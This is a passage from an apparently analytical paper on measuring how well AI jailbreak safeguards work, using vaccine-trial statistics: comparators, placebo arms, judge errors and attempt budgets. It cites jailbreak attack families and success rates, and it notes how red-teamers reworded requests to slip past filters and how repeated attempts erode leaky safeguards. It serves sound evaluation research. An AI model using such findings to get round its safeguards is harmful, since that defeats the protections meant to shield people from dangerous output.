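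Retraining a safeguard for the same model can also change the result. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, trained small add-ons that make a model harder to jailbreak, repeating the training with three random seeds. Against one set of attack prompts, which had an ASR of 56% on the unmodified model, three copies of one design had efficacies of about 22%, 54% and 92%. If they had trained only the first copy, they could not have detected this variation by sending more requests.

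*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration. That seems right for safeguards, because a test with 40,000 requests may involve only one model, whereas a vaccine trial with 40,000 participants involves 40,000 immune systems.

### Choosing the comparator

A model on public release usually has several protections already, so the developer has to say which of them the unguarded arm keeps. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, give figures that show how much this matters. They describe filters, called classifiers, that Anthropic trained to screen what goes into a model and what comes out. They compared four set-ups, starting from a helpful-only model, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests. The efficacies follow from their approximate ASRs:

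| Set-up | ASR | Efficacy against helpful-only | Efficacy against harmlessness-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 16% | | |
| Harmlessness training | 14% | 12.5% | |
| Harmlessness training and input classifier | 2% | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| Harmlessness training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 96.9% | 96.4% |

Harmlessness training has an efficacy of $1 - 14/16$, or 12.5%, against the helpful-only model. The two classifiers together have an efficacy of $1 - 0.5/14$, or 96.4%, against the harmlessness-trained model. The 12.5% is imprecise, since rounding alone could put the actual efficacy anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

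Adding the output classifier to a model that already had the input classifier lowered the ASR from 2% to 0.5%, an efficacy of 75%. The ratios for successive layers multiply, so $0.875 \times 0.143 \times 0.25$ gives 0.031, which corresponds to a combined efficacy of 96.9%. But how much each layer appears to contribute depends on the order in which the layers are added. The input classifier was added before the output classifier and removed 12 percentage points, which left only 2 for the output classifier to reduce. If the developers had added the output classifier first, its contribution would probably have looked much larger.

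The right comparator depends on the decision. Sharma and colleagues note that most deployed models relied on harmlessness training alone, so the 96.4% figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to add classifiers, while the 96.9% figure measures the effect of all the protections together. The two are close here because harmlessness training did so little against these prompts.

The prompts are an odd sample because Sharma and colleagues drew them at random from an earlier exercise in which people had tried to jailbreak a model guarded by the classifiers. Red-teamers often changed the meaning of a question to get past the filters, and Sharma and colleagues think this is why even the helpful-only model had an ASR of only 16%. An attacker facing that model could have asked the question directly. The comparison is like a vaccine trial in which both groups were exposed only to a strain that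 had evolved to escape the vaccine and had become less infectious as a result. These ASRs also count prompts, whereas the ASR as defined here counts requests. Counted by request, the guarded system did far worse in the human exercise, since every one of the ten target questions received a reasonably detailed answer in at least four reports.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a separate automated test, with improved classifiers and 5,681 jailbreak attempts. The ASR fell from 86% for the harmlessness-trained model to less than 5% with classifiers, so the efficacy was above 94%. The comparator was again a harmlessness-trained model, but its ASR was higher than the previous 14%, largely because the researchers had removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

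A safeguard can also get credit for refusals that the model would have made anyway. Zhang and colleagues tested a text-only filter on requests that arrived as images, which it could not read. The system refused 91 out of 100, but the filter had blocked none of them. They also compared the ASR with and without a filter on Pixtral, a model that answers such requests more readily. The ASR was 60% without a filter, 59% and 61% with two text-only filters, and 2% with a filter that reads images. The image-reading filter therefore had an efficacy of about 97%, and the other two had roughly zero. Without an unguarded arm, or with one that refuses nearly everything, nobody could tell the effective filter from the other two.

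### Placebo arms

The control group in the BNT162b2 trial received saltwater injections, which gave them everything except the active ingredient. Models have no expectations about treatment for a placebo to control for, but retraining changes a model through both the safety content of the training material and the act of training itself. A placebo arm, trained in the same way on material without the safety content, could separate the two effects.

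Lowet and Kurzeja did something very similar. They generated about 18,000 documents, mostly stories, from Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. They generated a similar number from a handbook on careful work that contained no ethics, then trained matching add-ons on each collection. The add-on trained on the handbook documents should have had no effect on jailbreaks.

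In most of the single-turn tests, the control add-ons made attacks more likely to succeed. In one, the attack success rate rose from 24% to about 56%. Lowet and Kurzeja considered whether these add-ons had learned the opposite of refusing, but applying them in reverse also weakened the model's defences. They think that training on any such collection shifts the model away from its usual state and damages its safety behaviour, as earlier work had found for harmless fine-tuning in general.

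An efficacy figure can therefore differ a lot between the untouched model and the placebo. These are calculated from averages over the three seeds:

| Attack and type of add-on | Untouched ASR | Placebo ASR | Constitution ASR | Efficacy against untouched | Efficacy against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM, activation steering | 23.6% | 56.3% | 12.1% | 49% | 78% |
| Past tense, low-rank adapter | 35.2% | 14.3% | 4.7% | 87% | 67% |

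Using the placebo as the comparator raises the efficacy in the first row and lowers it in the second, where the placebo happened to protect the model. A developer deciding whether to install the add-on should use the untouched model as the comparator, because nobody would deploy the placebo. The placebo comparison is for researchers who want to know whether the constitution itself reduced jailbreak success.

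The closest equivalent to a saline placebo is to test the same model twice with no safeguard. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from one model, so any apparent effect must be noise. For a safeguard, the developer would run the unguarded arm twice and calculate efficacy as if the second run had been guarded. With an attack success rate of 40% and two independent sets of 200 requests, the result would fall between about −27% and 21% in 95% of such tests by chance alone. Using the same requests in both runs should narrow this range, and the remaining variation shows how much the model's own randomness contributes.

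### An interval for 95%

Suppose attacks succeed on 80 of 200 requests in the unguarded arm and 4 of the same 200 in the guarded arm. The ASRs are 0.40 and 0.02, so efficacy is $1 - 0.02/0.40$, or 95%. Treating the arms as independent, the log-scale formula used for vaccine trials gives

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{80} - \frac{1}{200} = 0.2525$$

and a 95% interval from about 87% to 98%.

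The arms are not independent, because they share their requests. Let $a$ be the number of requests on which attacks succeed in both arms, with $b$ and $c$ as before. The paired version of the variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{paired}} = \frac{b + c}{(a + b)(a + c)}$$

If the four requests that got through the safeguard also succeeded without it, then $a$ is 4, $b$ is 76 and $c$ is 0. The variance is $76/(80 \times 4)$, or 0.2375, and the interval still runs from 87% to 98%. Pairing barely helps here because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only four successes in the guarded arm.

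Pairing narrows the interval more when the safeguard is weak. Suppose 200 requests are run in both arms, and jailbreak successes fall from 100 without the safeguard to 80 with it, an efficacy of 20%. Of these requests, 75 succeed in both arms, 25 only in the unguarded arm and 5 only in the guarded arm. The formula for independent arms gives an interval from just above 0% to 36%, while the paired formula gives 10% to 29%.

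Clustering, by contrast, increases the variance. Many test sets contain several versions of one request, and if one version gets through, the others are more likely to. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found intraclass correlations of 0.39 and 0.69 among attempts at the same harmful behaviour for two families of attack. This correlation is 0 if the attempts are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With $m$ versions of each request and a correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of roughly $1 + (m-1)\rho$. If the 200 requests in the example were 40 requests in five versions each, a correlation of 0.39 would multiply the variance by about 2.6, and the interval would run from about 76% to 99%.

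The definition of ASR used here counts five versions of one request as one. Many published tests instead count every prompt and treat the prompts as independent. In the automated test by Sharma and colleagues, all 5,681 attempts targeted the same ten questions, but the error bars come from the simple binomial formula, so they are probably much too narrow for claims about other questions. Miller found that accounting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an estimate by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

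Resampling whole requests accounts for both pairing and clustering. The analyst draws 200 requests at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the results for each one from both arms. All versions of a request stay together in every draw. The analyst calculates the efficacy from each draw and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the estimates is the 95% confidence interval. When human red-teamers are the unit of randomisation, the analyst should resample red-teamers instead, since 20 people trying ten requests each are closer to 20 observations than to 200.

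### When nothing gets through

Resampling fails if the guarded arm has no successes, because every draw gives an efficacy of 100%. The developer can still put an upper limit on the guarded ASR. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of no successes in 200 independent requests would be $(1-p)^{200}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1.5%, so higher rates are hard to reconcile with the result. With 80 successes in 200 unguarded requests, efficacy is at least $1 - 0.015/0.40$, or about 96%, ignoring the smaller uncertainty in the unguarded ASR. It would be wrong to report 100%. A sensible report would give the counts, 0 of 200 against 80 of 200, and an efficacy of at least 96%.

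The same clean result is much weaker evidence if few attacks worked to begin with. With 8 successes in the unguarded arm, the limit falls to about 63%, and with none, the result provides no evidence about the safeguard. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar point about red teaming in general. A failed attack is evidence that a model is safe only if the attack would have been more likely to work on an unsafe one, which an unguarded arm can test directly.

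Kaur also calculates that ruling out a success rate of 1% at the 5% level takes 299 prompts without a single success. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. This assumes the prompts are roughly independent, so 299 rewordings of ten requests would not be enough.

### Reporting the absolute risks

A safeguard that lowers the ASR from 40% to 2% has an efficacy of 95%, and so does one that lowers it from 0.4% to 0.02%. Over 10,000 requests, the first prevents 3,800 successful attacks and lets 200 through, while the second prevents 38 and lets 2 through. The absolute risk reduction, which is the unguarded ASR minus the guarded ASR, is 38 percentage points for the first and 0.38 for the second. The first safeguard therefore prevents one success for every 2.6 requests attacked, and the second prevents one for every 263.

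Readers can't tell from the 95% alone which of these applies, so both ASRs should appear beside it. The two tests by Sharma and colleagues are a real example, with efficacies of 96.4% and a little over 94% but absolute reductions of 13.5 and more than 81 points.

The low-risk version is also much harder to measure. A guarded ASR of 0.02% means one success in 5,000 requests, so a developer would need about 20,000 requests to see four successes, the number the earlier interval was based on.

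In a vaccine trial, the absolute reduction depends on how common the disease was at the time, which is why it was only 0.84 percentage points for BNT162b2. In a safeguard test, it depends on which requests and attacks the developer chose. A 38-point reduction therefore can't be used to predict how many jailbreaks a safeguard will prevent after release, when most conversations involve no attack.

### Wrongful refusals

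The main side effect of a safeguard is that it refuses harmless requests. A vaccine's side effects fall on the person it protects, but these refusals affect ordinary users, while much of the benefit goes to people who might have been harmed by somebody else's request. Testing only harmful requests would miss this side effect, so the developer also has to run harmless ones through both arms and report the difference in refusals.

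The efficacy and the refusal rate must come from the same version of the safeguard, which is easy to get wrong with Constitutional Classifiers. The system that people spent thousands of hours attacking refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. The improved classifiers in the automated test raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Pairing that increase with the 96.4% from the component comparison would describe a safeguard that Sharma and colleagues never tested.

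Even 0.38 percentage points can mean many refusals, because harmless conversations are much more common than attacks. Suppose 100 conversations in every million are jailbreak attempts like those in the automated test. The classifiers would stop at least 81 that would otherwise have succeeded, and would refuse about 3,800 harmless conversations. That may well be a good trade when the risk is chemical weapons, though it might not be for milder harms.

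Making a filter stricter usually raises its efficacy but also makes it refuse more harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues tested two text filters on 100 plainly worded harmful requests. WildGuard blocked all of them, and Llama Guard blocked 81. But their figures imply that WildGuard also blocked about 78% of harmless requests written to look suspicious, compared with about 10% for Llama Guard. On ordinary harmless requests, the rates were about 13% and 1%. Sharma and colleagues accounted for this tradeoff by first setting limits on wrongful refusals, then choosing the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Tuning two safeguards to the same limit allows a fair comparison of their efficacy.

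## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

The efficacies so far have taken the judge's verdicts as given. In a vaccine trial, investigators decide who is a case using a case definition, which lists the qualifying symptoms and test results. They write it before the trial starts because the same vaccine can have quite different efficacies under different definitions. Likewise, a safeguard's efficacy can vary with the definition of a successful attack. Its developer also has to account for the judge's mistakes, since the judge applying the definition is often a fallible model.

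### One vaccine, several efficacies

In the blinded part of the trial of mRNA-1273, Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, 744 people in the placebo group and 55 in the vaccine group had COVID-19 with symptoms, for an efficacy of 93.2%. For severe disease, the counts were 106 and 2, for an efficacy of 98.2%. For infections without symptoms, the counts were 498 and 214, for an efficacy of only 63.0%.

The 63.0% is hard to interpret because a vaccine that turns an illness into a symptomless infection prevents a case of illness but adds a symptomless one. Counting every infection, with or without symptoms, avoids this problem and gives an efficacy of roughly 80%.

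Investigators can also weight cases by severity. Pajon, Paila and colleagues (2022), in *Initial analysis of viral dynamics and circulating viral variants*, scored each participant in the same trial: 0 for no COVID-19, 1 for illness without a hospital stay, 2 for illness with one and 3 for death. One minus the ratio of the mean scores was 93.2%, the same as the unweighted figure, presumably because nearly all the cases scored 1. Adding half a point for each symptomless infection lowered it to 91.2%. (The counts of 498 and 214 would lower it to about 84%, so this analysis probably defined those infections more narrowly.)

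Comparing the efficacy of two products can be misleading if their trials defined a case differently. *Reply to Hodges et al* gives an example from a dispute about the cost-effectiveness of two antibodies that protect infants against the respiratory virus RSV. The main endpoint in one antibody's trial required at least one sign of lower respiratory infection or severe disease, while the other trial required at least two. Efficacy is often higher against more severe disease, so comparing the main efficacy figures would tend to favour the antibody with the stricter definition.

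### Three grades of jailbreak

A jailbreak can also succeed to different degrees. The model may fail to refuse but produce nothing relevant, it may answer the question badly, or it may give an answer that is correct and useful. These correspond roughly to infection, symptomatic disease and severe disease. Here is an invented test in which the same 200 requests go through both arms:

| Vaccine endpoint | Jailbreak endpoint | Unguarded | Guarded | Efficacy |
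|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | Any non-refusal | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Symptomatic disease | On-topic answer | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| Severe disease | Correct and useful answer | 80 | 4 | 95% |

Efficacy rises with severity here, as it often does for vaccines, but it doesn't have to. A filter might stop clumsy attacks that would have produced poor answers anyway, but miss skilled attacks that get good answers. Its efficacy would then be lowest for the most severe endpoint.

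Published studies use different endpoints. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the success criteria of seven jailbreak studies. In one, an attack succeeds if the response contains no refusal phrases. In another, the response must directly answer the prompt, and in others it must be harmful or break a company's policy. *JailMeter*'s own criterion, which is close to the bottom row of the table, requires the model to understand the harmful intent and give a complete answer, as it would to a harmless question.

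The choice of what counts as success can change an ASR greatly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three open-weight models, using the same 50 requests, and scored the results with three judges. The first was a keyword rule that counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a language model following a published rubric, which gives refusals zero and scores other responses on how specific and convincing they are.

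A family of translation-based attacks succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under the keyword rule, 94 (62.7%) under the classifier and 4 (2.7%) under the rubric. It ranked first of the eight attacks with the first two judges and last with the third. Nguyen and colleagues then read 50 of the responses from one model and found that in 31 of them the model had neither refused nor helped, but had merely translated the request back into English.

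If a safeguard stopped the 4 responses that passed the rubric but none of the other 140, its efficacy would be 100% under the rubric and about 3% under the keyword rule. Both figures would be calculated correctly, but the 100% would be very imprecise because it would be based on only 4 successes.

Another attack had no successes under the classifier but 56 out of 150 under the rubric, so the rubric is not always stricter. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to show which judge was right. They tested three small models, did not repeat the full experiment, and used the rubric judge's underlying model in some of the attacks. None of their comparisons involved an added safeguard, so the study shows how much an ASR can depend on the judge, but not how much a real safeguard's efficacy would.

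They advise defining success separately for different harms. Instructions for a dangerous activity may need to be correct to help anyone, whereas a harassing message can cause harm as soon as the model writes it.

### Whether the answer is any good

A jailbroken model's response can be specific and convincing but wrong. Checking whether instructions for a weapon would work takes expertise, and nobody wants to test them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They then jailbroke the models and checked their answers against the correct ones.

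They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{U_{\text{base}} - U_{\text{jailbroken}}}{U_{\text{base}}} = 1 - \frac{U_{\text{jailbroken}}}{U_{\text{base}}}$$

where $U_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the original model, before it learned to refuse, and $U_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answered. This is one minus a ratio again, with accuracy in place of risk. Eight kinds of attack got past the refusals at broadly similar rates, but some cost almost no accuracy while the worst reduced it by 92% on mathematics problems.

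Those models were from 2024. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that jailbreaks reduced the benchmark performance of the weakest of five newer models by an average of 33.1%, but that of the strongest by only 7.7%.

The tax affects efficacy only if it differs between the arms. If $U$ is the accuracy of the answers that attackers obtain in each arm, efficacy against correct answers is

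$$1 - \frac{ASR_{\text{guarded}} \times U_{\text{guarded}}}{ASR_{\text{unguarded}} \times U_{\text{unguarded}}}$$

If jailbreaking lowers the accuracy of answers by the same proportion in both arms, efficacy does not change. But a safeguard might force attackers to use methods that garble the answers more. If a safeguard has 90% efficacy against on-topic answers, and 60% of those answers are correct in the guarded arm and 90% in the unguarded arm, its efficacy against correct answers is about 93%. The difference between the two efficacies should be small for a model that loses little accuracy when jailbroken.

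### How judge errors change the ratio

Once the developer has chosen an endpoint, the judge still has to recognise it. Let $\alpha$ be the true ASR, the share of requests on which the attack really succeeded. The true positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it marks as successes, and specificity is one minus the FPR. For one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the ASR a developer should expect to measure:

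$$E(ASR) = TPR \cdot \alpha + FPR \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose the true ASRs are 40% without the safeguard and 2% with it, so the true efficacy is 95%. The judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly marks 5% of failures. The measured ASRs are

$$0.9 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.39 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 0.067$$

and the measured efficacy is $1 - 0.067/0.39$, or about 83%. With 200 requests, the judge would record about 13 successes in the guarded arm, and roughly 10 of them would be false.

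Substituting the formula into both halves of the ratio shows where the loss comes from. Writing $\alpha_0$ for the true ASR in the unguarded arm,

$$\text{measured efficacy} = \text{true efficacy} \times \frac{(TPR - FPR)\,\alpha_0}{(TPR - FPR)\,\alpha_0 + FPR}$$

If the FPR is zero, the fraction is exactly 1 whatever the TPR. A judge that misses half of all successes still gives the right efficacy, as long as it misses half in both arms, but it leaves fewer successes to count, which widens the interval. If the FPR is above zero, the fraction is below 1 and the measured efficacy is too low. In the example the fraction is 0.87, so even a perfect safeguard would appear to have 87% efficacy.

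A judge's false positives lower measured efficacy more when few attacks succeed to begin with. If the unguarded ASR were 4% instead of 40%, the same judge would reduce a true efficacy of 95% to a measured 38%. Vaccine trials routinely face this problem because most participants never fall ill. If the BNT162b2 trial had wrongly counted 1% of its healthy participants as cases, its measured efficacy would have been about 44% instead of 95%. That is a good reason to require a positive laboratory test as well as symptoms, as the mRNA-1273 trial did.

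The simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* showed almost no bias when the test missed the same share of cases in vaccinated and unvaccinated people and gave no false positives. When specificity fell to 99%, the estimated odds ratio was 8% to 38% too high, depending on the setting. An error of 38% would make a true efficacy of 90% look like about 86%.

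*Bias in vaccine effectiveness studies of clinically severe outcomes* (Hansen, 2024) gives an example similar to the jailbreak problem. In a hypothetical million vaccinated and million unvaccinated people, COVID-19 puts 100 of the first group and 2,000 of the second in hospital, so efficacy against hospitalisation is 95%. Another 398 vaccinated and 1,960 unvaccinated people are infected but in hospital for unrelated reasons. Counting them too brings the totals to 498 and 3,960, and measured efficacy falls to 87.4%. In another example, where the vaccine prevents only 20% of infections, a true efficacy of 92% against hospitalisation is measured as 55.6%.

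In these examples every false case is still an infected person, so the error pulls the estimate towards the vaccine's efficacy against infection, but never below it. A judge that seldom mistakes a refusal for a success should have a similar effect, because its false positives will mostly be rambling or irrelevant non-refusals. The measured efficacy should then move towards the efficacy against non-refusals, which in the invented table above means from 95% towards 50%.

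### How good the judges are

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares two judges, GPT-4 and a keyword rule, with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses. Both judges missed 13.2% of the real successes, but GPT-4 wrongly marked 4.8% of the failures as successes, while the keyword rule wrongly marked 53.2%. If the true ASR were 40% without a safeguard and 2% with it, the measured efficacy would be 83% using GPT-4 and 19% using the keyword rule.

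A larger check comes from Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, who ran four automated judges on 596 responses that people had already labelled. One was the classifier released with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the others were small general-purpose language models. Their false positive rates follow from the precision, recall and accuracy that Gao reports. The last three columns apply each judge's error rates to the same true ASRs:

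| Judge | Real successes caught | Failures marked as successes | Unguarded ASR | Guarded ASR | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16.0% | 48.5% | 17.6% | 64% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 12.6% | 33.5% | 13.6% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 1.2% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 74% |

A less accurate judge can give a more accurate efficacy estimate. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of the responses and Qwen2.5-7B on only 62%, but Qwen2.5-7B's estimate is closer to the true efficacy of 95% because most of its errors are missed successes, which cancel in the ratio of the two arms' success rates. Qwen2.5-7B still isn't a good choice, because in a test with 200 requests it would record about 15 successes in the unguarded arm and two or three in the guarded arm, which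 would make the interval very wide.

These figures may not be typical, because Gao used one dataset, did not tune the language models' instructions, and left stronger commercial models for later work. False positive rates may also be lower in a real guarded arm, where many responses are plain refusals that any judge can recognise.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, use the HarmBench judge to calculate the percentage by which a defence lowers the ASR, averaged over five attacks. For each attack, this is the same calculation as safeguard efficacy, although they don't present it as a vaccine-style measure. If the judge made errors at a rate similar to the one Gao found, their percentages would tend to understate how much the defences reduced attack success.

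Repeated attempts add to the problem because, when a request counts as broken if any of its responses passes the judge, each response is another chance for a false positive. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate per response would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 independent chances. Accumulated false positives may partly explain why the keyword rule reached an ASR of 100% when they sent unchanged requests 100 times each. A developer therefore needs the judge's error rates for whole requests as well as for single responses.

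### Errors that differ between the arms

So far the judge has had the same error rates in both arms. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where the error rates differ. Attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the judge is more likely to mark a response as a success on the second system, whether or not the attack succeeded. As a result, the measured ASR is 0.46 on the first system and 0.60 on the second.

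If these were the guarded and unguarded arms, a safeguard that did nothing would have a measured efficacy of 23%. If they were swapped, the measured efficacy would be −30%. Equal accuracy does not prevent this error, because accuracy combines missed successes and false positives into one figure.

This happens with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for successful attacks, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Other researchers found that measured ASRs fell as a model's responses got longer, which could also be due to judge error.

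A safeguard changes how a model responds, so the judge's error rates are likely to differ between the two arms. A filter that replaces harmful text with a fixed message makes responses easier to judge. If the FPR fell to zero in the guarded arm and stayed at 5% in the unguarded arm, the earlier example would give an efficacy slightly above 95%. Retraining could make responses harder to judge if the model learned to discuss a harmful topic without revealing anything dangerous. With an FPR of 10% in the guarded arm, the measured efficacy would be about 70%.

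### Correcting the figure by hand

The remedy is for people to judge some of the responses from each arm and use their verdicts to estimate the judge's errors there. Rearranging the formula for the expected ASR gives a correction:

$$\alpha = \frac{ASR - FPR}{TPR - FPR}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models used as judges. In the running example, $(0.39 - 0.05)/0.85$ recovers 0.40 and $(0.067 - 0.05)/0.85$ recovers 0.02, so the corrected efficacy is 95%.

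Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for both arms can give the wrong answer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this for a judge comparing two models. On a set of biology questions, one judge's TPR minus FPR was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, sharing the error rates between models led to a confident result in favour of the wrong model. The smaller the difference between TPR and FPR, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch.

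The same mistake can produce an impossible efficacy. Suppose the judge's FPR is 5% in the unguarded arm but 2% in the guarded arm, where the measured ASR is 3.8%. Subtracting the unguarded arm's 5% from 3.8% gives a negative ASR and an efficacy of about 104%.

Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its recorded successes that are real. Using the same precision for both arms would leave the efficacy at 83%, because the precision cancels in the ratio. But in the running example, precision is 92% in the unguarded arm and 27% in the guarded arm, and multiplying each ASR by its own arm's precision gives an efficacy of 95%.

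So the most useful responses to check are those the judge marked as successes, especially in the guarded arm. With 200 requests, the judge would mark only about 13 successes in the guarded arm, against 78 in the unguarded arm, and reviewers could read them all. They would also need to read a random sample of the other responses to estimate how many successes the judge missed. This is harder in the guarded arm, where the judge would miss less than one success on average among the other 187 or so responses, so a sample of 50 would usually contain none. For a test this small, it may be simplest to read every guarded response.

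The reviewers shouldn't know which arm a response came from. In the mRNA-1273 trial, the people assessing participants did not know who had received the vaccine. A developer can mostly achieve this by removing model names and shuffling the responses from both arms together. Responses that consist only of a filter's standard message would reveal the arm, but they need no review if they count as failed attacks by definition. A retrained model may still be recognisable from its style. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording whether reviewers knew the model or attack and how they settled disagreements, and protecting them from unnecessary exposure to harmful material.

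Some safeguard studies already do part of this. For *DoubtProbe* (2026), which tests a jailbreak defence, three experts labelled 50 responses for each type of attack, and the researchers chose the judge that best matched the majority vote. It agreed with the experts 98.3% of the time. That is high, but a single agreement rate can't be used for the correction because it doesn't separate false positives from missed successes. If all the disagreements were missed successes, and the judge missed the same share of successes in both arms, the efficacy estimate wouldn't change.

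A correction also makes the result less certain. In a simulation of a malaria vaccine study, *Power and sample size considerations for test-negative design with bias correction* found that allowing for an imperfect test removed the bias from the efficacy estimates but spread them over a wider range. A small sample of human labels can make the estimated error rate imprecise. GPT-4's false positive rate of 4.8% in the test on 100 responses was 3 mistakes in 62 failed attacks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Across that range, a safeguard with a true efficacy of 95% could have an uncorrected efficacy anywhere from 66% to 92%, and the developer wouldn't know how much to correct it. Fiedler resamples both the human-labelled responses and the test items when calculating an interval, so that it covers the uncertainty from both.

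## Fixing the number of attempts

Even with a perfect judge, a safeguard's efficacy can depend on the attempt budget $N$, the number of tries an attacker gets on each request. One safeguard might have 90% efficacy at every budget, while another has 90% for a single attempt and 37% for a hundred. The difference comes from how the protection works, which vaccine researchers have had to consider since the 1980s.

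### Leaky and all-or-none vaccines

Leaky vaccines lower every recipient's risk at each exposure instead of protecting some recipients completely, as all-or-none vaccines do. The term "leaky" came from work on malaria vaccines in the 1980s, as Halloran and Struchiner recall in *Invited Commentary* (2024).

The two kinds can give the same attack rate when everyone has one exposure, but their attack rates differ after more exposures. Edlefsen (2014), in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*, imagines a leaky vaccine that halves the risk per exposure, in a trial where some people have about one exposure and others about nine. If every exposure would infect an unvaccinated person, the vaccine lowers the attack rate by 50% among people with one exposure but only by $0.5^9$, or 0.2%, among people with nine, even though it works equally well against each exposure in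 both groups.

Smith, Rodrigues and Fine worked out in 1984 which measures of efficacy stay constant under each kind of protection. White, Griffin and colleagues (2010), in *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response*, set out the leaky case for malaria. Suppose unvaccinated people become infected at a steady rate $\Lambda$ and the vaccine blocks a share $v$ of infectious bites. After time $T$, efficacy by cumulative incidence is

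$$VE_{CI} = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-(1-v)\Lambda T}}{1 - e^{-\Lambda T}}$$

This starts close to $v$ and falls towards zero, because even vaccinated people all get infected eventually. Efficacy by incidence rate stays at $v$ however long the trial lasts. Most participants in a malaria trial may become infected before it ends, so investigators mostly use rates of first infection.

For an all-or-none vaccine, by contrast, cumulative incidence in the vaccine group is always the same fraction of that in the control group, so $VE_{CI}$ is constant. Efficacy calculated from incidence rates rises over time, because the fully protected people keep adding time at risk without falling ill.

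It is hard to tell which kind of vaccine one has. *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* calls the way vaccines fail in individuals "often impossible to measure". In a field trial nobody counts the exposures, and a person can have a first infection only once. A red team controls every attempt and can try the same request a thousand times, so a developer has a much better chance of finding out which kind of safeguard it has.

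### Two safeguards with the same one-attempt efficacy

Suppose each attempt on a harmful request succeeds 10% of the time in the unguarded arm and 1% of the time behind a leaky safeguard. Assume for now that every request is equally hard and that attempts are independent. If $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$ASR_N = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

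An all-or-none safeguard can match the leaky one at a single attempt by blocking 90% of requests completely and leaving the other 10% as easy to jailbreak as before.

| Attempts per request | Unguarded ASR | Leaky: guarded ASR | Leaky: efficacy | All-or-none: guarded ASR | All-or-none: efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 90% | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 85% | 6.5% | 90% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 37% | 10% | 90% |

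The leaky safeguard works as well on the hundredth attempt as on the first, and each attempt fails 99% of the time. Efficacy falls because the unguarded ASR can't go above 100%, while the guarded ASR keeps climbing towards it. After 1,000 attempts the efficacy would be practically zero.

Efficacy by cumulative hazard doesn't have this problem. For the leaky safeguard it is

$$VE_{CH} = 1 - \frac{N\ln 0.99}{N\ln 0.90} = 90.5\%$$

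and $N$ cancels, so the figure is the same at every budget. The odds version moves in the opposite direction from cumulative incidence, from 91% at one attempt to 94% at ten and more than 99.99% at a hundred. A developer with only the two ASRs at 100 attempts could therefore report 37%, 90.5% or 99.99% without making an arithmetical mistake.

The leaky safeguard multiplies the attacker's work by ten at any budget, raising the average number of attempts needed to break a request from 10 to 100. That could well stop somebody typing prompts by hand, but it is a small obstacle to a script.

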